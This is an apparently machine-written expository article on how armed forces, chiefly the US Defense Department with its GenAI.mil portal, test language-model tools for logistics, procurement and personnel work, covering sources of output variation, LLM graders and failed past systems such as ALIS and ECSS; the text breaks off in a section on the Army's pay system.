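# Testing and assurance of language-model tools in military logistics and administration

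## Military software testing and the arrival of language models in office and depot work

A language-model tool is software in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, writes, summarizes, answers questions or chooses actions. Armed forces now use these tools for support work such as finding repair instructions, drafting contract documents, writing personnel evaluations and reporting to legislatures. Military organizations normally test software before they rely on it. The aim is assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will do what someone claims it will do in a stated use. Language-model tools make assurance harder because they are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. Established test methods were developed for software that gives the same output every time.

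The best-documented case is the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a department-wide portal to commercial language models. Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* that about 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September 2026.

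### How the military traditionally approves software

An army that wants a program to order spare parts for a vehicle depot begins with written requirements. The organization that will use the program states what it needs, a senior official in the service approves the statement, and the program manager (the official responsible for buying and delivering the system) turns it into a specification for a contractor. One line might read, "When the stock of a part falls below its reorder level, the system shall, within one minute, order enough to restore that level." The wording is deliberately precise so that someone can check whether the system meets the requirement.

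Test engineers then write at least one test for each requirement and keep a table linking the two, so that they can easily spot a requirement without a test. For the requirement above, a tester sets the reorder level at ten, reduces the stock to four and checks that the program orders six. The expected answer, six, is the test oracle, which is whatever the tester uses to judge whether an output is right. An oracle can also be a rule or an expert's judgment, but a known answer takes the least work to use and leaves the least room for dispute.

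In developmental testing, the contractor's engineers and then government testers look for faults and check the system against its specification. The program manager uses their results to decide what to fix and when the program is ready for its users.

In operational testing, supply clerks and mechanics do their ordinary work with the program, using the depot's slow network and untidy records. The larger services each have an operational test agency, independent of the program office, which judges whether the system is effective (it gets the job done) and suitable (it is reliable enough, and the people who have it can run and maintain it). A program can pass every developmental test and still fail this one, for instance because clerks type part numbers in a format the requirements didn't cover. On major programs, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the work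 and reports to Congress. A senior acquisition official, called the decision authority, receives the testers' findings and decides whether to field the system.

A program needs separate security approval before it can run on government networks. An authorizing official reviews the system's protections and remaining weaknesses and, if the risk is acceptable, signs an authorization to operate, usually for a limited period. The authorization does not cover whether the program works correctly, such as whether it orders the right number of parts.

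Acceptance is the act by which a contracting officer, or someone acting for that officer, acknowledges that a delivered product conforms to the contract. After that, the government generally owes payment and can reject the product only on narrow grounds, such as hidden defects or fraud. Acceptance often comes before operational testing, so the government may already own a program when its users discover that they can't work with it.

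Software also changes after delivery. When the contractor patches the ordering program, testers rerun the old tests, called regression tests, to check that what worked before still works. If the program ordered six parts before the patch and orders seven after it, the patch broke something, and the program manager holds the release. A change that affects security also goes back to the authorizing official.

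Few programs now take these steps one at a time. The *DT&E of Software Guidebook*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, recommends integrating and automating contractor testing, government developmental testing, safety assessment, security certification and operational testing as far as practicable, and letting each organization reuse the others' results. The office wrote it for teams that release software in short cycles, and wants them to include realistic operating conditions in early tests. These practices speed up the sequence but still assume that a correct result today is good evidence of a correct result tomorrow, until somebody changes the program or its environment.

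### Language models, retrieval and agents

Developers train a large language model on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage, then train it further to follow instructions. The model answers a question in small pieces, computing each piece from all the text before it. The software commonly picks among likely pieces at random, which is one of several reasons that asking the same question again may produce a different answer.

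A language-model tool consists of the model, the standing instructions it receives with every question, the documents it can draw on, and the interface people use. Two offices can build different tools on the same model, such as an assistant that answers only from a truck's repair manual and another that turns a supervisor's notes into an award citation. A good test result for the repair assistant is weak evidence that the citation tool works well.

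The characteristic fault of these tools is hallucination, output that states something false or unsupported by the sources as if it were fact. A model asked for the tightening torque of a bolt may confidently supply a number in the right units even without the manual, because producing plausible text does not by itself involve checking it against anything. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* describes the output of such models as "convincing but not always correct". Such errors are hard for a reviewer to catch because a hallucinated torque value looks just like a real one, whereas an ordinary program that fails often stops or shows an error message.

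The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the tool searches a document collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them. Users can then get answers from current documents that the model never saw in training, and can check those answers if the tool shows its sources. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs the GenAI.mil portal, announced in June that it was moving GAMECHANGER, a search tool holding more than 50,000 defense policy documents, onto the portal (CDAO, 2026).

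Retrieval can introduce its own errors. The search can return a manual for the wrong vehicle variant, or a superseded edition, which the model then summarizes accurately. Even when the search finds the right page, the model's answer can depart from it. CDAO's launch announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), credited retrieval and a link to Google Search with making outputs reliable and "dramatically" reducing the risk of hallucination, but it gave no error rates from before or after they were added.

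An agent is a language-model tool that takes several steps and acts on other systems. A simpler tool tells a clerk which part to order, but an agent might read the repair record, look up the part, fill in the order and submit it. If the agent looks up the wrong part, it will order that part unless something stops it.

Officials use "agent" more loosely than this definition does. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the research and engineering directorate, said that personnel had built 100,000 agents in about two weeks. By May 1, a press release quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) had raised the count to "hundreds of thousands". Neither figure distinguishes agents that can act on other systems from saved instructions for a recurring chore, and many are probably the latter. Both kinds are a problem to test, because a test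 organization built around a few hundred large programs has no obvious way to examine 100,000 small ones made by their own users.

### Three kinds of work

To fix a fault, a mechanic has to find the right procedure in technical manuals that may run to thousands of pages, check that it applies to this variant of the vehicle or aircraft, and follow it in order. A language-model tool can find the procedure and put the steps in plain words, but a wrong torque value or a missing step can put a machine out of service or kill the people who depend on it. Shop-floor workers may take up these tools later than office staff. Glassman told DefenseScoop that he did not expect every employee to use GenAI.mil, since the department has "a lot of people turning wrenches". Repair paperwork is a more immediate use. An OpenAI official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) suggested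 that logisticians could use the company's model to reconcile supply and maintenance updates and to draft transportation requirements.

In procurement, contracting staff write solicitations (the documents that invite bids), compare the bids with the stated criteria, record why one company won, and order parts under existing contracts. Language-model tools look attractive for this work because most of it is reading and writing under fixed rules. A false statement about a bid can send the contract to the wrong company and give a losing bidder grounds for a legal protest that delays the purchase.

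In military personnel and administrative work, supervisors write evaluations and award recommendations, and staffs write job descriptions, policy papers and reports to Congress. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave job descriptions and annual congressional reports as typical uses of GenAI.mil (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). An invented or omitted achievement can decide a promotion, and a false figure in a report can mislead the legislators who set the budget.

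### The growth of GenAI.mil

Before GenAI.mil, the military services had generative AI tools such as NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and AskSage. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and on December 9 it opened the GenAI.mil portal with a government version of Google's Gemini. In an email quoted by Joint Base San Antonio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the portal as a tool for "every member of the Department of War".

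DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reports that within two months, every branch except the Coast Guard had made the portal its preferred platform. The Air Force was retiring NIPRGPT, and the Navy had made GenAI.mil mandatory for its users. The article also cites critics who pointed to an apparent lack of rigorous training and evaluation before Hegseth told practically everyone to use it.

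Gemini was the only model family on offer for almost nine months. On August 31, 2026, it was joined by ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's version of its product for the department, and Grok for Government, from Elon Musk's merged xAI and SpaceX. Anthropic's Claude was not added. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal judge ruled the designation illegal in late August. Model versions also change. When ChatGPT Mil launched, a person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that users had GPT-5.4 Terra and would soon get GPT-5.6 Terra.

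Officials say about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before GenAI.mil. Michael dates that figure to December 2025, while James Mazol, deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, dates it to the start of President Trump's second term. The published counts then rose quickly and flattened over the summer of 2026. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported a count in early July that was nearly as high as the one Mazol gave in late September. Days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a much higher count.

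| Date (2026) | Users of GenAI.mil | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| February 2 | 1.1 million | DefenseScoop |
| April 23 | more than 1.2 million | DefenseScoop |
| May 1 | more than 1.3 million | DefenseScoop |
| June 12 | 1.5 million | DefenseScoop |
| June 23 | more than 1.6 million | CDAO |
| July 2 | almost 1.7 million | Kelley |
| September 22 | 1.7 million | Harper |
| September 24 | more than 2 million in one week | Graham |

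The last two rows cannot both be right if they measure the same thing, because a portal cannot have had fewer users in total than in a single week. Perhaps Mazol was repeating a summer figure. Regular use is lower in any case. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, but Mazol estimated in September that about half a million did so "pretty much every day". Mazol also said that the department would extend the models from its unclassified network to its secret and top-secret ones.

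### What could count as evidence

The best-documented testing of these models concerns security. GenAI.mil's tools are certified for Impact Level 5, the highest level for cloud systems that handle sensitive but unclassified data. Work on a version of ChatGPT fit for such data began in February 2026 and took about six months. A former defense official, who called the process "arduous," told Nextgov that the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the closed environment in which a model runs, and the National Security Agency looks for ways that an attacker might get in or the model might get out. The preparation also includes anticipating what users will ask. This work addresses the authorizing official's question about security, but it doesn't measure how often the model misreads a repair manual.

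Other official claims have the same problem. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* cites 100% uptime since launch as evidence of the platform's "proven reliability." Uptime measures whether the service is available, not whether its answers are correct. Michael's example of a congressional report that takes five hours of staff time instead of 200 is about speed. Glassman gave an example about quality, in which a short-handed team used GenAI.mil for a report to Congress and called it the best they had written in five years. But Glassman did not name the report, and the team was judging its own work. Asked about efficiency gains more broadly, Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all of them and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with word processors.

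On hallucinations, Michael said that there is "risk in everything", that guardrails and written policies are in place, and that the same rules apply as to a web browser. The comparison works for misuse, since a policy can forbid certain requests in either tool, but it works less well for error, because a browser does not write the pages it displays. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes a more practical safeguard, which is that users with three models can now get "a first, second and third opinion". Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, since models that learned from much the same text, or received the same outdated manual, can make the same mistake.

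The evidence for the depot's ordering program was a list of requirements with a pass beside each. Testers can rarely produce such a list for a language-model tool. There may be hundreds of acceptable summaries of one bid, with no single number like the six to check them against, and one good summary does not guarantee that the next will be good. How good the output has to be also depends on the job. An error rate that nobody would mind in job descriptions would be intolerable in brake repairs. It also depends heavily on whether the reader is likely to notice a mistake before acting on it. What evidence, then, can show that such a tool is good enough for a particular piece of work?

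## Why the same question can get different answers, and which software tests stop working

The depot's ordering program produces the same order from the same stock record because its instructions fully determine the result. A language-model tool's output can vary because of how it picks words, the arithmetic on the server, the text it receives and, for an agent, the systems around it. Testers need to know which of these is causing the variation, because fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

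### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is the probability of choosing it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, an adjustable setting. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through an example in which a customer-support agent has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

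| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, the agent does something other than look up the order in about 36% of runs, even when the request is identical. Because each token depends on the ones before it, a single different choice can change the rest of the answer. Such a choice becomes more likely as the answer gets longer. Even if the most likely token had a 99% chance at every step, only about 37% of 100-token answers would use the most likely token throughout.

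The random draws come from a program that produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed, so a tester who controls the seed and everything else can replay a run. A seemingly simpler option is to set the temperature to zero. The formula would then divide by zero, so in practice the software takes the highest-scoring token each time instead of drawing at random.

Even setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical output. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the variation at temperature zero mainly to batching, rather than to parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, which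 had been a common explanation. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds up the numbers for each request. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a mechanic's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

The company, an AI developer, gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new code was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a separate trial with a smaller model,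 although the company had done little to optimize it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repeatability is a tractable engineering problem, and describes a design that limits most of the slowdown to requests that need repeatable answers.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the processors running a model can also change its answers. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, because they write out long intermediate steps over which an early rounding difference can grow.

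Users also word the same question differently. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, measured how this affects answers at temperature zero. They took 500 problems from each of three standard test sets, had one language model reword them, and had another discard any rewording that changed the correct answer, which left about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, solved 93.4% of the grade-school math problems as originally worded, but only 38.2% of them in every version. It correctly answered a problem about the total thickness of four books when the wording was very polite or addressed to an artist. When the rewording broke the problem into a string of smaller questions, Phi-4 replied that there wasn't enough information.

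The 38.2% sounds worse than it is, because even a model with an independent 95% chance of getting each of 20 versions of a problem right would get all 20 right on only 36% of problems. The eight models in the study were also small by current standards. Still, mechanics will word the same question in many ways, and a tester who tries one wording has checked only one of them.

In a tool that uses retrieval, a new edition of the manual or a change in the search settings can alter the answer even when the question and the model stay the same. Hydari and Iqbal point out that when the retrieved text changes, the model receives a different input, so asking the same question again is not a true repeat. The supplier can also replace the model or adjust the serving software without telling users, who may notice only that the answers are different.

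An agent's behaviour also depends on the state of the systems it works with. An agent that orders parts reads a stock level that has changed since its last run, partly because of its own last order. Other systems may respond late or not at all. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that agents resolving software issues often take more than 40 steps, so a misreading at the start can go unnoticed until much later.

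Testers can hold much of this constant by saving the retrieved passages, replaying recorded replies from other systems and, on servers they control, fixing the model version and how batches are handled. This is very useful for tracing a fault, but the results may not hold for the live tool that mechanics will use.

### Varying, unpredictable and wrong output

Suppose a manual gives a torque of 120 newton-meters. If a tool words its answer differently each time but always gives 120, the variation is harmless. Another tool might always give 150, in exactly the same words. Its answer is repeatable but wrong, and adjusting seeds or batches will not correct it.

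Another tool always gives 120 when the mechanic asks for "the torque" and 150 when the mechanic asks "how tight". Its output doesn't vary for the same input, but a mechanic can't predict when it will be wrong. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls this fault brittleness. It can make test results irreproducible in practice, because testers may be unable to recreate an input exactly.

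Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure properties such as consistency and predictability separately. Their score for consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They measure predictability by whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. If it does, users can tell which answers to check. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

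An average success rate does not show these differences. Two agents may both fail on 5% of jobs, but a depot can keep an agent away from the jobs it fails on if they are known and always the same, whereas somebody has to check everything done by an agent that fails at random.

### Test methods that stop working

The test of the ordering program checked whether its output was exactly six. If a tester had saved the most common of Thinking Machines Lab's 80 different answers as the expected result, 922 of the 1,000 runs would have failed, including any that differed only in harmless wording. Exact matching still works when the output is a single value in a fixed format, such as a part number.

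Huo and colleagues explain that the same test of an agent can pass in one run and fail in the next, although nobody has changed the agent. If a table links each requirement to one test, a pass therefore shows only that the tool can meet the requirement. Measuring how often it does so takes many runs and many wordings. The requirements may also be incomplete, since people use generative models for tasks that nobody trained them for. For this reason, the Department of Defense guidebook warns that testers may need to find out which other tasks a tool is reliable for.

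Code coverage is the share of a program's instructions that the tests have run. In the ordering program, a gap in coverage might show that no test had tried an out-of-stock part. A language model runs largely the same code for every question, and what it has learned is stored in billions of numbers, not in separate branches of code. One question about brakes can run nearly all of that code without showing whether the model can answer questions about transmissions. Huo and colleagues suggest instead measuring which kinds of prompts, tool use and sequences of steps the tests have covered, but there is no widely accepted standard for how much coverage is enough.

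Testers of ordinary software also save work by dividing inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike. If a stock of four triggers the right order, a stock of three or five should too, because the same rule applies. Thakur and colleagues' rewordings of a problem should form one class, since they share a meaning and an answer, yet the models got some right and others wrong. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from its test office, explains that comprehensive testing of a large system depends on interpolating between test points, and that machine learning has no underlying theory to support this. The guidebook compares the problem with testing an aircraft, where engineers know from physics that behavior can change abruptly near the speed of sound, so they know where to look. A learned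 model's failures can occur intermittently anywhere in its range.

When a regression test fails after an update, the cause may be a real fault or random variation in the tool's output, and a pass may also be due to chance. If testers have no known right answer and save the tool's current output as the expected one, the test will treat any errors in that output as correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study of ordinary code in which language models wrote tests from faulty programs. The tests treated the faulty behavior as correct, and their detection rate fell from 25% to about 14%.

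Some tests still work because they don't depend on exact text. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. Rewording the mechanic's question shouldn't change the torque, and swapping the order of two bids shouldn't change the winner. With an agent, testers can ignore its wording and check the result, for example whether the database now holds one order for six parts. Both kinds of test still need repeated runs, and metamorphic tests can miss a consistent error, since a tool that wrongly gives 150 newton-meters for every wording would pass.

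### Deciding whether free text is right

Without a single expected answer, like the ordering program's six, testers have trouble deciding whether an output is right. This is called the test oracle problem. They have to rely instead on reference answers, rules, expert graders or a second model.

Testers can judge every run by the same standard if an expert writes a reference answer in advance. But they still have to decide whether a differently worded answer matches it, and a good summary may include a valid point that the expert left out. Having a model write the references is cheaper but riskier. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) examined two small models that wrote expected outputs for programming tasks. Those expected outputs agreed with the outputs of accepted programs only 28% to 59% of the time, depending on the model and the tasks. Larger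 models would probably do better, but their references would still need checking.

Rules can confirm that an answer contains "120 newton-meters" and cites a page that exists. They are fast and always produce the same result for the same answer, but they catch only the errors their author thought of, so the right torque for the wrong bolt would pass. A strict rule also rejects good answers, such as "twelve" when the rule requires "12". Partly to avoid such rejections, Thakur and colleagues used a language model to score answers.

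An expert would probably notice the wrong bolt, but experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) cites earlier work that put inconsistency among people comparing generated texts at about 20%.

The cheapest way to grade free text in bulk is to give a second language model a list of criteria. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early finding that strong models agreed with human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time. But two graders who both tossed coins to choose between answers would agree half the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

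κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as graders and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of chat answers that people had compared in pairs, the best grader, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51.

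Chance agreement probably doesn't explain that whole gap, because 84.9% agreement on two evenly balanced outcomes would give a kappa of 0.70. The percentage excludes pairs that people had called ties, but the kappa apparently includes them.

The graders' ranking changed with the kind of material they graded. On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a kappa of 0.84 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on the chat answers but twentieth on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.28. Grading chat answers well is therefore weak evidence that a model can check repair steps.

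A grader can also be consistent and biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated their verdicts, but an answer's position influenced them. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased grader would choose each position half the time. The two models deviated from that by 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points. In a bid comparison, such a grader could favor a company because of its place on the list. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a similar problem with scores. Two small models gave highly repeatable scores to 300 answers, but even the better one's scores correlated at only 0.34 with those of nine human raters, and both models were too generous.

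Language models used as graders can give different verdicts on the same comparison. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's own most common verdict, and on one question 56% did. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so pairs with clearer differences should produce fewer reversals. Rephrasing the grading instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) looked for a style of instruction that consistently raised agreement between graders and found none.

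Repeating the grading can average out random reversals, but it can't remove errors that the tool and the grader share. Models tend to favor text they generated, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. Switching to another company's model may help less than expected. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies. Testers should therefore have experts grade a sample of the same kind of work first, and measure how far the model's grades differ from theirs.

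### Rule-based automation and learned models

The February 2025 guidebook gives five reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components:

- Model outputs are unpredictable in practice.
- Small changes in the input can change the output.
- Some models are too complex and opaque for testers to follow how they reach a result.
- The parameter spaces have so many dimensions that testers can't try all the combinations.
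- Outputs depend in complex ways on the training data. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, add that this makes the effects of corrupted data hard to find.

Frequent changes to the systems add to the problem. Nobody tried every possible input to the ordering program either, but a limited set of tests was enough because the results carried over to untested cases. The guidebook's main concern is that these factors undermine that inference from tested to untested cases. It recommends measuring worst-case performance separately from average performance and having testers deliberately look for failures between the planned test points. It says less about generative AI, calling the testing of such models a discipline "in its infancy". Jordan and Sparrow said in June 2025 that a planned second edition would cover generative AI.

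The guidebook does not extend these concerns to procedural AI, programs that follow rules written by people. Examples include conventional grammar checkers and robotic process automation, which carries out routine steps such as copying data between office systems. According to the guidebook, procedural AI is "just software" for testers, with the usual testing challenges.

A conventional program that copies invoice numbers into a payment system can do a lot of damage, but an engineer can read the rule it followed, correct it, and use the old regression tests to check the rest. To correct a language model's answer, an engineer has to change its instructions, the documents it uses or its training, and any of these changes can make previously correct answers wrong.

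Many tools combine a language model with ordinary code. In an agent that orders parts, the model might interpret the mechanic's note while ordinary code checks the part number against the catalog, calculates the quantity and blocks any order above a set limit. The old test methods still work for that code, so leaving less to the model reduces how much testers have to examine in new ways.

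## How earlier automated logistics and personnel systems failed

The F-35's logistics system, the Army's personnel system and a supply system that the Air Force abandoned were all conventional software, and all three ran into serious trouble. The main causes were wrong records, faulty connections to older systems and requirements too vague to test against. Random variation in output played little part. A language-model tool that reads the same records can have most of these problems too.

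### ALIS and the missing parts records

F-35 squadrons use the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) to track parts, manage repairs, plan missions and keep training records. Development began in 2002, with the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, as prime contractor, and ALIS grew to more than 65 applications. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, visited five of the ten American F-35 sites and spoke to pilots, mechanics and supply staff for its report *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020).

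Some F-35 parts come with an electronic record that shows, among other things, how much longer the part can stay in use. Under F-35 policy, an aircraft is cleared to fly only when ALIS holds the records for all its installed parts. If a record is missing or corrupt, ALIS signals that the aircraft should stay on the ground, even when the mechanics know they fitted the right part correctly. Someone then has to get the record corrected, or a squadron leader has to decide to fly anyway.

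Users at all five sites said the records were frequently wrong, corrupt or missing. One site had between 0 and 400 record problems a week over six months in 2019, and squadron leaders commonly let an aircraft fly with more than 20 of them. Many spare parts arrived without a record. The Pentagon's inspector general found that 213 of the 263 parts delivered to one site in June 2018 had none.

In such cases ALIS applied its rule correctly. A tester who deleted a part's record and checked that ALIS grounded the aircraft would have recorded a pass. The rule was no help to the mechanic because the records no longer matched the parts on the aircraft.

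Units made up for the bad data with their own labor. People at one site estimated that they spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year manually tracking information that ALIS should have captured, roughly the work of three to five full-time employees. One Air Force site had 20 people working full time as "ALIS expeditors", who followed up problems and pressed the contractor to solve them. Users considered these workarounds risky because someone could overlook a critical item in a spreadsheet, and a squadron that kept overriding false alerts might override a real one.

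Sites also gave GAO several figures for the time that aircraft spent on the ground.

| Period | Hours grounded | Share of possible flight hours | Reason the site gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 to September 2019 | 9,262 | 9% | Unresolved requests to the contractor, mainly about parts records |
| Six months | 2,200 | Not stated | Waiting for the contractor to resolve requests about parts |
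| October 2018 to September 2019 | 16,221 | 2% | ALIS problems, such as missing or wrong records |
| Fiscal year 2018 | 3,246 | 0.5% | ALIS problems |

The 9% is less alarming than it looks because it comes from a total of about 100,000 possible hours, compared with about 800,000 for the 2%. Officials who supplied the last two figures said they were incomplete because commanders sometimes flew aircraft that ALIS had flagged.

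Nobody knew how much ALIS affected the whole fleet, because the department recorded these groundings as supply or maintenance problems. In the year to September 2019, F-35s were able to fly at least one of their missions 59.5% of the time, against a minimum target of 75%, but GAO had earlier attributed the poor performance largely to a shortage of spare parts.

### What the testers measured

Test officials told GAO that they mainly checked whether each new version of ALIS performed better than the last, for example by comparing how long screens took to download. They couldn't check it against a standard because the department had never set one. GAO had recommended performance measures and targets in 2014, and the department had agreed, but it was still working on them in September 2019. The F-35's requirements document described ALIS only in broad terms, and the program office had relied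 on the contractor to lead the system's development.

Users agreed that ALIS had become faster. A comparison of download times could show that improvement even if the parts records were as bad as before.

Testers found many faults in ALIS. In September 2019 the contractor's list had about 4,700 open deficiencies, a third of them from 2017 or earlier. About 22% were in the two most serious categories, although program officials said these also included paperwork and requests for enhancements. The contractor was closing deficiencies faster than before, but new ones were arriving even faster. *Watchdog* (2020), a Military.com article, quotes a 2019 report in which the Pentagon's operational testers also criticized ALIS for its workarounds, its inaccurate data and the amount of support staff's time it took.

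More testing would not have been enough. The program was adding features while fixing faults one at a time, with too few developers to do both well. A 2017 review by the Air Force Digital Service, cited by GAO, traced many of the faults to design choices that were then 15 years old. For instance, applications had separate databases that sometimes conflicted. The reviewers recommended that the program stop adding features until it had reconsidered the design.

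Testers had also not established how long an F-35 unit could operate without ALIS. Its servers travelled in cases weighing about 200 pounds each, so squadrons sometimes left them behind and relied on internet connections that could be slow or absent. In 2018, GAO recommended testing extended disconnection. According to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, 2024), a unit operated F-35As with its squadron-level ALIS equipment offline in one such test in August 2023, but the test was limited and further testing was still necessary.

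### ODIN, the replacement

In 2020 the department announced that it would replace ALIS with the cloud-based Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). The program began with the hardware, and the F-35 Joint Program Office had fielded the first 14 sets by January 2022. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35 jet* (2026) describes a set as two cases weighing about 140 pounds together, whereas the old servers could weigh more than 800 pounds. ALIS software runs about twice as fast on the new machines.

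The software has taken longer. In February 2024 the new hardware was still running ALIS, and Defense Daily's *Start of F-35 ODIN Software Fielding to Squadrons Delayed Until 2025* reports that the start of ODIN software fielding had slipped by about two years. The transition was still under way in 2026, and a $47.6 million order announced that February covers work on both systems until December. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers fiscal year 2025, treats ALIS as the system that tracks maintenance and advises the program to verify security fixes in ALIS before moving its software to ODIN. The new computers solve the problems of weight and speed, but running the same software on them does not restore parts records missing from ALIS.

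### The Expeditionary Combat Support System

The Air Force began buying the Expeditionary Combat Support System (ECSS) in 2004. According to the Dayton Daily News, it planned to replace more than 200 logistics systems with modified commercial software. It canceled the program in November 2012. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations Releases Report on ECSS Program* puts the cost at more than $1 billion over eight years, and Nextgov's *Senate panel slams canceled Air Force IT program* (2014) puts it at $1.1 billion. Federal News Network reports that the Air Force got no usable capability from the program. According to the John Locke Foundation, finishing the system would have cost about $1 billion more, and nothing would have been ready to field until 2020.

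Senator John McCain, one of the subcommittee's leaders, said that the Air Force had no clear idea of what it wanted the system to do, and also blamed weak leadership and a culture that resisted change. The subtitle of the subcommittee's staff report, *The Air Force's Expeditionary Combat Support System (ECSS)*, calls the program a cautionary tale about the need for "business process reengineering", which means redesigning how people work before or while automating it. Commercial logistics software is built around particular ways of ordering, storing and accounting for parts. An organization that does these things in many different ways must either change its practices or pay to have the software rewritten to fit them.

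Problems with the requirements and management caused the failure well before operational testing could have helped. The Air Force never had a finished system for supply clerks to try. Without settled requirements, testers also had little basis for judging whether a result was right or wrong.

The Air Force's own reviewers were kinder, according to Federal Times' *Report details factors behind flameout on $1B Air Force logistics project* (2013). They blamed muddled governance and frequent changes of leadership, but believed the service could reuse much of the work. They said ECSS "wasn't the failure people think it was", because it had shown the Air Force how big the task was. That may be true, but the lesson was expensive, and one top manager called the capability the money had bought "negligible".

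### The Army's personnel and pay system

In January 2023 the Integrated Personnel and Pay System–Army (IPPS-A) went live for all 1.1 million soldiers in the active Army, the Reserve and the National Guard. The Army had spent more than $1 billion on it by then, according to Federal News Network. This version handles personnel information, and the Army is still developing the payroll part. Personnel data already affects pay, however, because a soldier whose promotion is missing from the record may be paid at the old rate.

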